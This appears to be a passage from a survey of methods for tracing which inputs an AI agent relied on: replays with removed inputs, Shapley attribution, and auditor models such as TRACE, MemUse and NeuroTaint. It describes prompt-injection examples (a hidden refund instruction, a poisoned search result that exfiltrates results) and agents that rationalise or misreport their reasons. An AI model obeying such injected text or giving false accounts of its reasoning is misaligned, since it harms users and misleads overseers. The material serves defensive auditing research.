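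A more basic limit is that the check cannot test whether the agent relied on an input it gives as a reason. The software can test the declared type by looking at the files, because the type is a claim about what a command will do. But the calendar assistant might explain the same edit with "use the project's default zone" or with "the reporter is in Berlin", and the changed files would be identical.

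The design of ImpossibleBench's tasks provides evidence of reliance that doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons. When a test expects a value that contradicts the specification and the agent's code returns exactly that value, the agent almost certainly took it from the test.

### Can reasons be recovered from saved state?

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) argue for recording an agent's reasons during the run because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. They propose that the agent fill in three fields at each step: its intent in taking the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changed its strategy. Their main example is an agent that investigates a database failure.

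They compare these fields with the state that agent software already saves, including messages so far, tool calls and their results. They argue that this state alone is not generally enough to reconstruct the reasons faithfully and in a standard form that is comparable across runs. They call this a non-identifiability argument. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce exactly the same data, so no analysis can tell them apart.

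Vispute and Kadam's clearest case is a pair of runs in which the agent checks the database's listener, the program that accepts connections. In one run, the agent is working through the system layer by layer. In the other, it has noticed "TNS" in an error message, which points to the listener. They stipulate that the tool calls and saved state are identical, so only the intent differs.

This case conflicts with their own assumption that the full text of every model response is available for later analysis, with nothing hidden. If the model wrote about its layer-by-layer plan in one run and about "TNS" in the other, the saved text differs and a reader can tell the runs apart. If all the text up to the tool call is identical, the same model will compute the same probabilities for its next step, apart from small numerical differences, so it is hard to see what the difference in intent would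 be. The case does work if the software fails to save some of the reasoning or receives it only in encrypted form. This happens often enough for the conclusion to matter in practice, but the cause is missing data, which better logging could partly fix.

Their other two arguments are about why extraction is difficult. A tool result doesn't include the agent's interpretation of it, and a model may express its conclusions in different words each time or not at all. Both points are reasonable and support using standard fields to compare thousands of runs. Neither shows that reconstruction is impossible, and Vispute and Kadam explicitly say they don't claim it is.

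Standard fields also don't guarantee that the reasons are true. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the fields contain only what the agent reports about its own reasoning. The agent may rationalise after the fact or write something plausible but empty. In the listener example, an agent that noticed "TNS" could still record that it was following a layer-by-layer plan. Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' case notes are also self-reported but still useful, and that researchers need structured records to study how accurate such reasons are.

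Vispute and Kadam also propose an independent check, in which separate software intercepts the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes and compares them with the agent's record. It could catch an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region but sent a request for Ashburn. Like EPISTEME, this check verifies what the agent did. They concede that it doesn't verify the agent's reasons, which would take evidence from outside the agent's account, such as re-runs or the model's activations. They plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 steps but report no results yet.

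In the paper's database example, the agent cites steps 2, 3 and 4 as the chain of evidence for its final verdict. It leaves out step 1, in which it found that the database's network name resolved correctly, and which the paper treats as exploratory. But in its entry for step 1, the agent wrote that the result ruled out a naming fault and that it would check the listeners next. If the name had failed to resolve, the agent would probably have investigated that instead. Step 2 therefore appears to have relied on the result of step 1, although the chain of evidence omits it.

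## Removing or changing an input and running the agent again

An investigator could test whether step 2 in Vispute and Kadam's database example relied on step 1 by changing the result of step 1 and letting the agent continue. This test is a replay, meaning a new run of the agent from a saved point, with or without a change to one input. Reliance is defined by what happens when an input is missing, and a replay can produce runs without that input, while a log or a self-report cannot. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* therefore ranks replay as stronger evidence than records of how information flowed through a run. But replays are expensive and easy to get wrong.

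### How a replay works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the calendar assistant's edit relied on config.py. The investigator first restores the state just before the edit, including the conversation, the files in the repository and anything else that could affect what happens next. The investigator then changes one input, in this case config.py, by deleting its text from the conversation, replacing it with something neutral, such as a settings file with no time zone, or contradicting it by changing the time zone, for example to Europe/Madrid. The investigator runs the assistant from that point many times with the change and the same number of times with config.py intact, counting how often it makes the edit in each case. The difference between the two rates estimates how much the assistant relied on the file.

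A saved state can leave out something that affects the rerun. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed program, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The snapshots matched byte for byte, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position as well made every run match. Comparing restored copies with each other would not have exposed the problem, because the copies agreed in all 24 states. It is unclear how much such errors matter in practice, because the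 final score never differed and the experiment did not use a language model.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simpler environment, a simulated back office for an online shop in which a tool always gives the same result for the same input and state. Before changing anything, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record exactly. A coding assistant's environment is rarely this predictable. Its commands may download packages or contact a live service, so repeating them could give different results or do real damage.

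The changed runs also have to be compared with fresh, unchanged runs, not with the original record. Canale and Soulis took 62 failed runs, restarted each at a random step with the agent's own original action, and let the agent continue five times. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, although nothing had changed. An investigator who had removed an input at those steps might have credited the removal with these successes. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same runs at the first action that could not be undone, such as a refund, only 3.5% of continuations succeeded. The unchanged runs therefore have to start from the same step as the changed ones.

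Chance can also decide the outcome of a coding task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes an agent whose fix failed a hidden test because of a typo in an error message. When the agent wrote the edit again from the same point with the same inputs, it used the correct wording and passed.

### A formal model of interventions

*Causal Agent Replay* writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

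Here s is the prompt the model acts on, a is an action, o is the tool result that came back and y is a score for the outcome. The paper defines five interventions on any step k:

| Intervention | What changes at step k |
|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing; the model draws its action again |
| Action | The investigator dictates the action |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool result |
| Context | The investigator edits the history |
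| Policy | A different model takes over |

The observation intervention suits config.py because the calendar assistant received that file as a tool result. AGENTS.md arrived with the start-up material, so removing it requires the context intervention. The resample is the control and measures how much the outcome varies by chance when the model decides again with the same information.

*Causal Agent Replay* also uses resampling to find the step at which a run went wrong. Resampling an early action means resampling all the later ones too, so a harmless first step can appear to matter simply because a later, more important decision came out differently. The paper therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, since this is the last point at which a new decision could still have prevented it. In the paper's demonstration, a customer-service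 agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The rule identifies the step at which the agent decided to comply, not the later tool call that issued the refund.

### When two inputs do the same job

The following numbers for the calendar example are invented. The investigator restores the run to just before the edit and counts how often the assistant makes the UTC fix, which assigns Europe/Berlin to timestamps without a zone instead of treating them as UTC. Both config.py and the output of the failing test contain "Europe/Berlin". The investigator runs the assistant 20 times in each of four conditions and leaves everything else in place, including the issue text. For simplicity, the assistant in this example edits immediately and never reopens a file.

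| In the conversation | Runs with the UTC fix | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| config.py and the test | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| config.py only | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| The test only | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |

Removing config.py alone has an effect of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.10

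The effect is only half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The calculation for the test is identical. But removing both inputs has an effect of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, about seven standard errors.

An investigator who removed one input at a time would find no sign that the edit relied on either, although it plainly relied on the pair, because when one is missing the other still supplies the zone. More runs would not solve this. Around 350 runs per condition would be enough to distinguish an effect of 0.05 from chance, but the two single effects would still add up to only 0.10 of the 0.75.

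The interaction measures the overlap:

0.90 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.15 = −0.65

When the agent has neither input, adding config.py alone raises the rate by 0.70, and so does adding the test alone. If the effects added up, adding both would raise it by 1.40, which is impossible for a rate. Adding both actually raises it by 0.75, so the interaction is 0.75 − 1.40 = −0.65. A negative interaction means the inputs can substitute for each other, while a positive one means each has more effect when the other is present.

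Shapley shares, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect between the inputs. Each input's share is the average change it makes when added, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive. If config.py comes first, it raises the rate from 0.15 to 0.85, a change of 0.70. If it comes second, it raises the rate from 0.85 to 0.90, a change of 0.05. Its share is therefore

(0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.375

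The test gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.75.

The Shapley shares divide the credit between two inputs when either would have been enough. They do not mean that the assistant took the zone from config.py in half of the runs. It might always have copied the zone from config.py and used the test output only when the file was missing, and the counts would be the same. The effect of 0.05 is also correct, because it shows that the assistant would usually have made the edit without config.py. Anyone who publishes such shares should also give the rates for all four conditions.

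Changing one input so that it contradicts another can distinguish cases that deleting an input cannot. If the investigator changes config.py to Europe/Madrid, leaves the test output alone and finds that 16 of 20 edits now assign Madrid, the assistant evidently gives config.py priority when the two disagree. The same method would help the reviewer find out whether Berlin came from config.py or from the issue. The result isn't conclusive about the original run, where the inputs agreed, and a visible conflict may make the assistant check more carefully than it did before.

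Security researchers use a similar four-way design against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's next action with the user's request kept or masked and the tool result original or cleaned. It runs each combination more than once, without letting the actions take effect. If a suspicious action still appears when the request is masked but disappears when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the more likely source.

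### Tests with known and unknown answers

*Causal Agent Replay* tests its calculations on two artificial systems with built-in causes. In the first, the middle one of three steps determines the outcome, and the method identifies it. In the second, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley shares are 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. They add up to 0.909, close to the exact answer of 0.91. When the steps are tested separately, their effects add up to more than this total, because each step looks almost fully responsible while the other stays bad. Testing one thing at a time can therefore overcount causes that need each other, just as it undercounts inputs that can replace each other.

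These results show that the arithmetic works, but not that replay finds the right causes in a real agent, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that *Causal Agent Replay* proposes measuring how often a replayed agent repeats its original action but gives no figure.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer 1,000 questions that each require several facts. In runs with more than one step, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons. The median effect was zero for the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps.

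Some documents mattered only because of what the agent looked up next. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage identified her as Linda Lingle but did not give her party. Without that passage, the agent would not have known whom to search for. But a later passage about her party would change nothing if the agent had already read that she was a Republican.

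Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put 35.7% of the documents in the first group, where removal made the run worse even though the document alone did not help a separate reader answer the question. That share is probably too high, because each comparison uses only one run with the document and one without. They set the model to always choose its most probable output, which reduces random variation, but any change to a prompt can still change the rest of the run. On average, removing a document slightly improved the answer and the next search, and added 0.13 steps. If most of the apparent effects reflected real reliance, removal should have made the answers worse on average. Deleting irrelevant text of the same length would help show how much of the effect came from disturbing the prompt.

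### Withholding a decisive record

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, removed information that agents should need before they act. In their simulated tasks, an agent has to gather evidence and then do something consequential, such as refund a duplicate charge. In 43 cases that called for a single action, they made one decisive record unavailable without changing the task or the tools. They tested three agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

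Withholding the record cut the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the agent. But the agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the runs without it. In 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues also altered a record so that it ruled the action out, which cut the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

On average, then, the decision to act relied on the record. It is less clear why the agents still acted in some runs without it. They may have found the remaining evidence sufficient, or they may have been going to act whatever the record contained. Lin and colleagues ran each case only once without the record, so their results show average reliance across cases, but not how strongly any one action relied on the record. They also make claims only about observable behaviour, not about what the model relied on internally.

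All three agents queried the affected tool more often when the record was missing. The DeepSeek agent averaged 1.12 queries per run with the record in place and 2.57 without it. In this experiment, the record stayed unavailable however often the agents queried the tool, but a coding assistant can usually get the missing text back. If the investigator deletes config.py from the conversation but leaves it in the repository, the assistant may open it again and write the same edit. The replay would then show almost no effect, even if the assistant could not have written the edit without the file.

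If config.py is removed only from the conversation, the assistant may read it again from the repository. Each way around this changes what the replay measures. Looking only at the very next action avoids the problem but captures only the input's direct effect. Deleting the file from the repository as well prevents the assistant from reading it, but any program that needs config.py would then crash, and the assistant would react to the crash. Serving an altered config.py both in the conversation and on disk is often the best option, because the program still runs. The investigator should also record how often the assistant tries to reopen config.py, because an assistant that does so in nearly every run is probably not ignoring it.

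### Influence that leaves the action unchanged

An input can affect a model without changing what it does. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, looked for such influence in the probabilities that open-weight models assign to an action. Their score for an action is

v = Σ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

where qₜ is the probability of the action's t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A higher score means that the model supports the action more strongly.

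In each of Liao and colleagues' 450 tasks, an agent has to choose its next tool call and the details of that call. The prompt contains eight removable pieces of information, including some that should not determine the choice, such as outdated memories or notes from untrusted sources. When the researchers added a statement that favoured a different choice and labelled it untrusted, the score of the correct choice fell by 1.098 on average. If the correct choice were a single token with a probability of 0.99, a fall of that size would lower its probability to 0.97, a difference that twenty replays would almost certainly not reveal.

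Liao and colleagues gave the models the same statement twice, once labelled as trusted and once as untrusted, and the label rarely changed the model's choice. It did so in 5.4% of cases when the statement favoured an incorrect choice, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct one. When the statement favoured an incorrect choice, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of cases and made a right choice wrong in 1.2%. The models partly discounted untrusted statements but did not ignore them.

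Removing one input can reveal the influence of another. In one task, a traveller has authorised two bags, but an outdated preference is for four. Qwen3-4B booked two bags with the full prompt. When Liao and colleagues removed the current authorisation, it booked four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it booked two again. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, an error appeared after one removal and disappeared after a further one. The researchers designed the tasks to contain such conflicts, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

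In the bag example, the model booked the right number when it had the full prompt, and the outdated preference probably made little difference, so the example doesn't show that the original booking relied on it. A safety evaluator would still want to know that the preference can matter when the authorisation is missing, because that might happen next time, but this is a finding about a different prompt. When Liao and colleagues scored combinations of inputs, those containing improper inputs stood out from chance on average across partial prompts, but not near the full prompt. Shapley shares also average over partial prompts, so a large share may mostly reflect situations that never arose in the run under investigation.

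### Unnatural gaps and diverging runs

Deleting text can leave a conversation that no real run would contain. Suppose we delete config.py from the calendar transcript, but the assistant's next message still reads, "The default zone is Europe/Berlin." The model can get the value from that message, so the file seems unimportant. Deleting the message too would remove some of the assistant's reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related problem, in which an investigator corrects an error in the history but not the damage it did to the files. The model is then given a history and files that could not have occurred together. They recommend restarting from before the error or changing the history and the files together.

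Filling the gap also affects the agent, so an investigator who replaces an input with a note about its absence is partly measuring the effect of the note. In a further test, Lin and colleagues kept the record missing but had the requester say that someone had already checked it and found it satisfactory. Despite its apparent reassurance, this one sentence reduced how often the agents acted, and its effect was larger than that of many real inputs. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, compared with 23, 20 and 23 when the record was missing and the sentence was not added.

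After an input is removed or changed, the new run can quickly diverge from the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested web agents by removing the option the agent had originally chosen at the first step. One step later, the original and changed runs made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the tenth step of one run with the tenth step of the other is therefore mostly meaningless. Investigators need to compare an outcome that exists in every run, such as whether the final code contains the UTC fix. They can then measure the input's total effect, but they may not be able to trace how it came about.

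Reusing the same random numbers across runs can reduce the differences that arise by chance. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) saves the random numbers behind the model's choice of each token and reuses them with an edited prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this approach for later work, because it is hard to match random numbers between conversations that have diverged. The approach also requires control over the model's sampling, which commercial services often don't offer. Their output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

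### The number of runs

If a transcript has ten inputs worth testing and each condition gets 20 runs, removing the inputs one at a time takes 220 runs, including 20 with nothing removed. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditions and 20,480 runs, and one run of a coding assistant may involve hundreds of tool calls. This much computation is one reason many methods have a model estimate the effect of removing an input instead of removing it and running the agent again.

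Liao and colleagues could test all 256 combinations of eight inputs because they computed each combination's score directly from the model's probabilities, without repeated runs. For longer prompts, they first screened inputs singly and in pairs, then analysed only the eight that seemed most important. The screening kept 92.0% of the improper inputs when there were 12 inputs, and 87.8% when there were 16. *Causal Agent Replay* instead estimates Shapley shares from a random sample of orders. An investigator who suspects that certain inputs are redundant with each other can often run far fewer tests. For the calendar edit, it would make sense to remove everything that mentions Berlin first, and to test those inputs separately only if the edit disappears.

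In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) tried to predict the effect of many documents from a test with a few. Agents read five posts in favour of office work or five matching posts in favour of remote work, then made six workplace decisions, such as where a company should hire. The difference between the two sets of answers measured how far the selection of posts had moved the agents. Usman repeated the test with 45 different posts, most of which leaned the same way. Across three open-weight models and six decisions, the short and long tests ranked the 18 effects similarly, with a Spearman correlation of .855 (1 would mean identical rankings). The short test flagged 9 of the 13 effects that met Usman's threshold for a substantial effect, with no false alarms.

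In three versions of OpenAI's Codex, the short test again ranked the effects well but predicted their size less accurately. The effects of the 45 posts were small, and none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. All the posts were synthetic and about remote work, and Usman warns that other fields, including software engineering, need separate tests. The method also measures the influence of a whole one-sided selection, so it cannot show whether one particular edit relied on config.py. It could still help an evaluator decide which agents deserve a full set of replays.

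## A separate model that reads the transcript

An investigator who cannot run hundreds of replays can give the transcript to another language model and ask it which inputs mattered. This kind of auditor model uses the least compute. Its simplest form takes one call and doesn't require rerunning the agent.

### What the auditor sees

The auditor receives the transcript, the action to explain and a list of candidate inputs. For the calendar edit, the list could contain the issue text, AGENTS.md, config.py, parser.py and the failing test. The auditor returns the inputs that appear to have mattered, with a reason for each, such as "AGENTS.md: the edit uses the module this file prescribes".

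The separate model receives the instructions, the visible reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It has no access to the probabilities that the agent's model gave to other actions, that model's activations or anything that model learned in training. It can't read encrypted reasoning, and the transcript may not show what the software removed when it compacted the conversation. It also has only one run and no example of what the agent does without config.py, so it has to guess that from the text and its general knowledge of how such agents behave.

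The auditor may also never consider an input that is missing from its list of candidates. A list built from the tool-call log, for example, will leave out AGENTS.md, which entered the prompt without a tool call.

### Working back from a mistake

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an auditor for agents whose instructions or reference documents contain errors. When a user complains, a model condenses the complaint into one sentence about the gap between what the user expected and what the agent produced. The auditor then gets this sentence and the whole transcript in a single call, with the steps in reverse order from the final answer back to the request. It is prompted to find the earliest step whose output contains the error but whose input does not, since any later step with the same error only passed it on.

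In the paper's main example, a clerk asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent reads a procedure document that requires extra review only above $50,000, checks the vendor, purchase order, contract and budget, and recommends the standard approval. An internal audit later objects because the company had lowered the limit to $25,000. The separate model that reads the transcript gives the procedure document a score of 0.85, the contract search 0.15 and every other step 0.10 or less. Two database results had pointed to a procurement review, but the agent ignored them because the procedure didn't tell it to check those fields.

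The clerk's request scores 0.00 because there was nothing wrong with it. But the agent's advice surely relied on the amount in that request, since under the same document a $60,000 invoice would have gone to extra review. The auditor looks for the source of an error, which is a narrower task than finding which inputs the agent relied on. The paper also treats a score of 0.85 as 85% of the responsibility, but the scores can't be shares of responsibility because they add up to 1.25 across the seven steps.

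Zhao and colleagues compared this method with a node-by-node one, which makes a separate call for each step to judge how much that step contributed. On ten long transcripts of 14 or 15 steps, the single call found the right step in 40% of cases and the node-by-node method in 20%. They attribute this to the way an error spreads, so that every later step seems to contain it and a model that looks at one step at a time cannot compare them. This explanation is sensible, but the difference is four transcripts against two, and an appendix to the same paper describes the two methods as equally accurate. The saving in calls is much better established, since the node-by-node method needs two more calls than there are steps, or 16 for a transcript of 14 steps.

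The paper reports that the auditor picked the right step 72.7% of the time on the full set of 60 failures (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%). No whole number of transcripts out of 60 gives 72.7%, so this may be an average or come from a smaller set. All the transcripts are synthetic. Zhao and colleagues defined the faults first and generated the transcripts from them, so they know the right answers.

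That design probably makes the task easier than it would be with a real agent. The auditor's prompt describes the agent's visible reasoning as the most useful evidence, because the agent names its sources there. In the invoice example, the agent writes that it is following section 4.2 of the procedure. Real agents often leave out of their reasoning an input that changed their answer, as the planted-hint tests showed.

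The auditor also cannot tell whether the right information existed somewhere the agent never looked. The company's knowledge base contained the new $25,000 policy, but the agent had searched only for the contract. TRACE therefore passes the auditor's answer to another model that can open the source files. For faults in the knowledge base, this model correctly chose whether to add missing content or correct old content in 83% of cases, compared with 33% without access to the files.

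### Crediting a memory entry only for what was new

Some coding assistants receive notes from earlier tasks, and a reviewer may want to know whether these notes change anything. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, built a system called MemUse to judge this from recorded runs. The judge is itself an agent, with one tool for searching the record and one for reading it. For each memory entry, it compares the text with what the assistant could already see and then follows the later actions and their consequences. It gives each entry five ratings, which the paper calls signals:

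| Signal | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the entry apply to the task or the agent's current aim? | true, false |
| Accuracy | Does the evidence confirm or refute its claim? | corroborated, uncontradicted, contradicted |
| Novelty | Does it add to what the agent could already see? | novel, confirming, redundant, undetermined |
| Influence | What did the entry shape? | acted on, selected, referenced, none, undetermined |
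| Observed effect | Did the resulting actions help or harm? | improved, no effect, harmed, undetermined |

"Selected" means the entry only led the agent to open a fuller version of the same note. The judge rates the observed effect only for entries the agent acted on.

An action that matches a memory entry is not enough for credit. The entry normally has to supply a specific fact or instruction that no earlier source had stated for the same purpose. The judge's prompt explains this with an entry which states that a function called fetch() needs a delay between retries. The agent first sees the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning it. The verdict depends on what happened at step 4:

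| What the agent did at step 4 | Novelty | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | redundant | none |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | confirming | undetermined |
| Printed the code, which has no delay | novel | acted on |

This rule stops an entry from getting credit for a plan that the agent already had. The third verdict, "acted on", applies even if a capable agent could have worked out the delay alone. It therefore means that the entry was the only recorded source of the idea, not that the agent would have acted differently without it. The first verdict can give the entry too little credit, because agents sometimes drop their plans and the entry may have led the agent to keep this one.

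The rule does account for overlapping inputs. If the calendar assistant had read "Europe/Berlin" in config.py and then again in the test output, a judge following the rule would mark the test's influence as undetermined, because the transcript doesn't show which source the assistant used.

Xu and colleagues also make sure that the judge reads what it needs to. For example, it can answer "none" only after reading every step in which the entry could have had an influence. The software sent back the judge's first answer for 949 of 15,271 groups of entries, mostly because the judge had ruled out any influence on the agent's work, or found only a slight one, before reading all the required steps. Of the 809 first answers that could be compared with the final ones, only 17 changed after further reading. These checks show that the judge had the evidence in front of it, but not that it interpreted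 the evidence correctly. Xu and colleagues have not measured the judge's agreement with people.

The MemUse study covered 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three memory systems in four configurations. The agents solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the tasks with memory and 73.0% without it. The judge assessed 172,194 memory entries and found that the agents acted on 714 of them, or about 0.4%. It rated 421 of these as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. Most entries were irrelevant, but the agents also left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the configuration.

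The judge also found influence that can't be seen in the final result. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, a stored procedure for a different bug led the agent to the wrong component. The agent then ruled out that component with its own test and solved the task. Of the 16 runs with harmful memory use, 5 succeeded, while 89 of the 383 with helpful use failed.

In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed. The judge found helpful memory use in only 6 of them. Chance can explain most of the rest, since the runs without memory differed from each other about as much, but influence that the judge missed would produce the same result. Xu and colleagues use "none" to mean that the judge found no established influence, not that the entry had zero effect. The judge also had the official fix for every task, which someone investigating a real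 run would not have.

The judging took 77,329 model calls, about five for each group of entries delivered together. Removing each entry in turn and running the agent 20 times without it would have taken about 3.4 million runs, which isn't realistic.

### Imagining an input away

An auditor can also answer the replay question by predicting what the agent would have done. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in NeuroTaint, a system that checks whether untrusted text, such as a web page, led an agent to make a risky tool call. NeuroTaint first checks whether the source's words or meaning appear in the call. If neither does, it uses a judge model.

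The judge's prompt describes the original history and a copy with one source replaced by a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant. The judge decides whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments in the altered history. It returns yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. A "no" triggers an alert.

In one test case, a poisoned search result claims that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent sends them there. The judge should conclude that the agent would not have done this without the search result. (The attacker's address appears in both the search result and the call, so a simple text search could have found this particular link.)

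The published prompt is only for a prediction of what the agent would do without the source, so the source is never removed. One of the paper's examples describes running the agent again with neutral text, which would be a real replay. The predicting model may also behave differently from the agent. A careful judge might predict that no sensible agent would send data to a stranger unprompted. That is a safe guess for an obvious attack, but it gives little help in working out which of two ordinary files the agent used when both mention Berlin.

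Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contain an influence that it should find. In 40 of these, the judge's prediction is the main evidence, and NeuroTaint caught 37. FIDES, an earlier system that mainly looks for a path from an untrusted tool to a risky one, caught 17. Cai and colleagues state that NeuroTaint finds substantially fewer of these cases without the judge, but the 37 out of 40 result doesn't show how many the other parts of NeuroTaint would have caught on their own.

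The benchmark's correct answers come from the design of each scenario, not from what happened in a given run. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the share of influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger agent blocked some of the attacks before it reached the risky call. The benchmark still counts those attacks as influences that NeuroTaint should have found, even if they changed nothing.

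Cai and colleagues also warn that the judge's confidence is self-reported and is not a calibrated probability. If it were calibrated, about nine in ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 would be right. Without evidence of that, a confidence of 0.9 cannot be used as one of the probabilities that define reliance, and it doesn't mean the source raised the chance of the call by 90 percentage points. NeuroTaint still uses this confidence to choose which source to report when several could have led to the same call.

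Imagining the removal of one source at a time misses inputs that can replace each other, just as actually removing them does. If two web pages both tell the agent to forward an email, a perfect judge would conclude that neither page was necessary, and NeuroTaint would raise no alert.

### Why distant causes are hard to find

The cause of an action can appear many steps earlier in the transcript. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,351 transcripts in which an agent carried out its task, did something harmful or refused an unsafe request. Each transcript has one labelled primary cause, and some of the harmful cases also have a chain of contributing steps. In one transcript, an instruction in the agent's stored memory led it to disclose bank records several tool calls later.

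A language model helped produce these labels. Software then checked, for instance, that each cause came before its effect, and another model reviewed whether the label made sense. Labels that failed either check went back to a model for repair. The paper also claims human review, but its description of the checking procedure doesn't include any. The reference answers are therefore largely a model's interpretation of the transcript, and an auditor that matched them would mainly show that its interpretation agrees with the model's. Requiring one primary cause also suits a planted attack better than an edit that either of two sources could have prompted.

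The two methods that Chen and colleagues tested do not read the transcript as an auditor does. They calculate how the probability of the action changes, either as each component of the transcript is added in order or when one component is removed from the full transcript. The first method ranked the labelled cause highest in 36.9% of transcripts and the second in 53.7%. Both did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action:

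| Action to explain | Adding: cause just before | Adding: cause further back | Removing: cause just before | Removing: cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Harmful action | 41.3% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 12.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |

Chen and colleagues explain that the steps in between are plausible competing causes. The removal method also measures only the direct effect. Once an agent has made several calls to carry out a request, its goal is clear from those calls, so deleting the request barely changes the probability of the next step. This may be why the figure for carrying out the task falls to 12.0%.

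The perfect scores in the first row mean little, since the only two candidates in those transcripts were the system instructions and the user's request. The causes "further back" were usually still close to the action. The average distance from cause to action was between 2.4 and 3.9 components, depending on the type of transcript, and the longest was 23, whereas a coding run can have hundreds of tool calls.

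An auditor that reads the text may have an advantage on long transcripts, because it can follow an explicit reference across many steps. But TRACE found the right step in only 40% of its ten long transcripts, well below its overall figure, so length seems to be a problem for these auditors too.

### A plausible story or a measurement?

The main objection to auditors that read transcripts is that they produce a plausible story rather than a measurement. Suppose two calendar assistants produce identical transcripts. One had memorised the published fix and would have written the same edit without config.py, while the other needed the file. The auditor receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different answers, and any firm answer about whether the assistant relied on config.py will be wrong for one of them. A stronger auditor can't solve this with the transcript alone.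 Agreement between two auditors doesn't settle it either, since both may have produced the same plausible story.

The agent's own account can also influence the auditor. If the assistant writes "use the project's default zone", an auditor will probably name config.py, even if the zone came from somewhere else. MemUse has its judge mark an entry as acted on when the agent explicitly credits it. In such cases the auditor is repeating a self-report. A transcript can also contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead its readers. Xu and colleagues sensibly instruct their judge to treat recorded text as evidence and not as instructions, but the judge may still be misled.

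An auditor's claim about which inputs mattered is a prediction that a replay can test. Investigators could collect an auditor's answers for runs they can repeat, then remove the inputs and count how often it was right. An auditor with a good record would be useful even though it measures nothing itself. The evaluations of TRACE and NeuroTaint instead used causes that researchers had written into the scenarios, and Xu and colleagues describe their verdicts as observations of behaviour, not counterfactual effects. None of these results shows how often a replay would confirm an auditor's answers.

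Such a test has to cover the inputs that the auditor left out as well as those it named. In the calendar example, the auditor named AGENTS.md, parser.py and the failing test, but not the issue or config.py. If an investigator removed the two omitted inputs together, the assistant would probably still choose Berlin, because the test output contains it, and the omissions would look harmless. The investigator could then restore them and remove the failing test, the only named input that contains the zone. With the invented figures from the replay example, the assistant would still make the UTC fix in 17 of 20 runs, because config.py, which the auditor missed, supplies the same value.

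As in the replay example, that second result wouldn't prove the auditor wrong about the original run, since the assistant may use config.py only as a fallback. An auditor may correctly describe the route an agent took even when a replay shows that the route wasn't necessary, so investigators need to decide whether they are testing which route the agent took or whether it needed that route. An auditor's good record also applies only to similar agents and tasks. Runs that nobody can repeat, such as those that depended on a live service, may differ from the runs used in the test.

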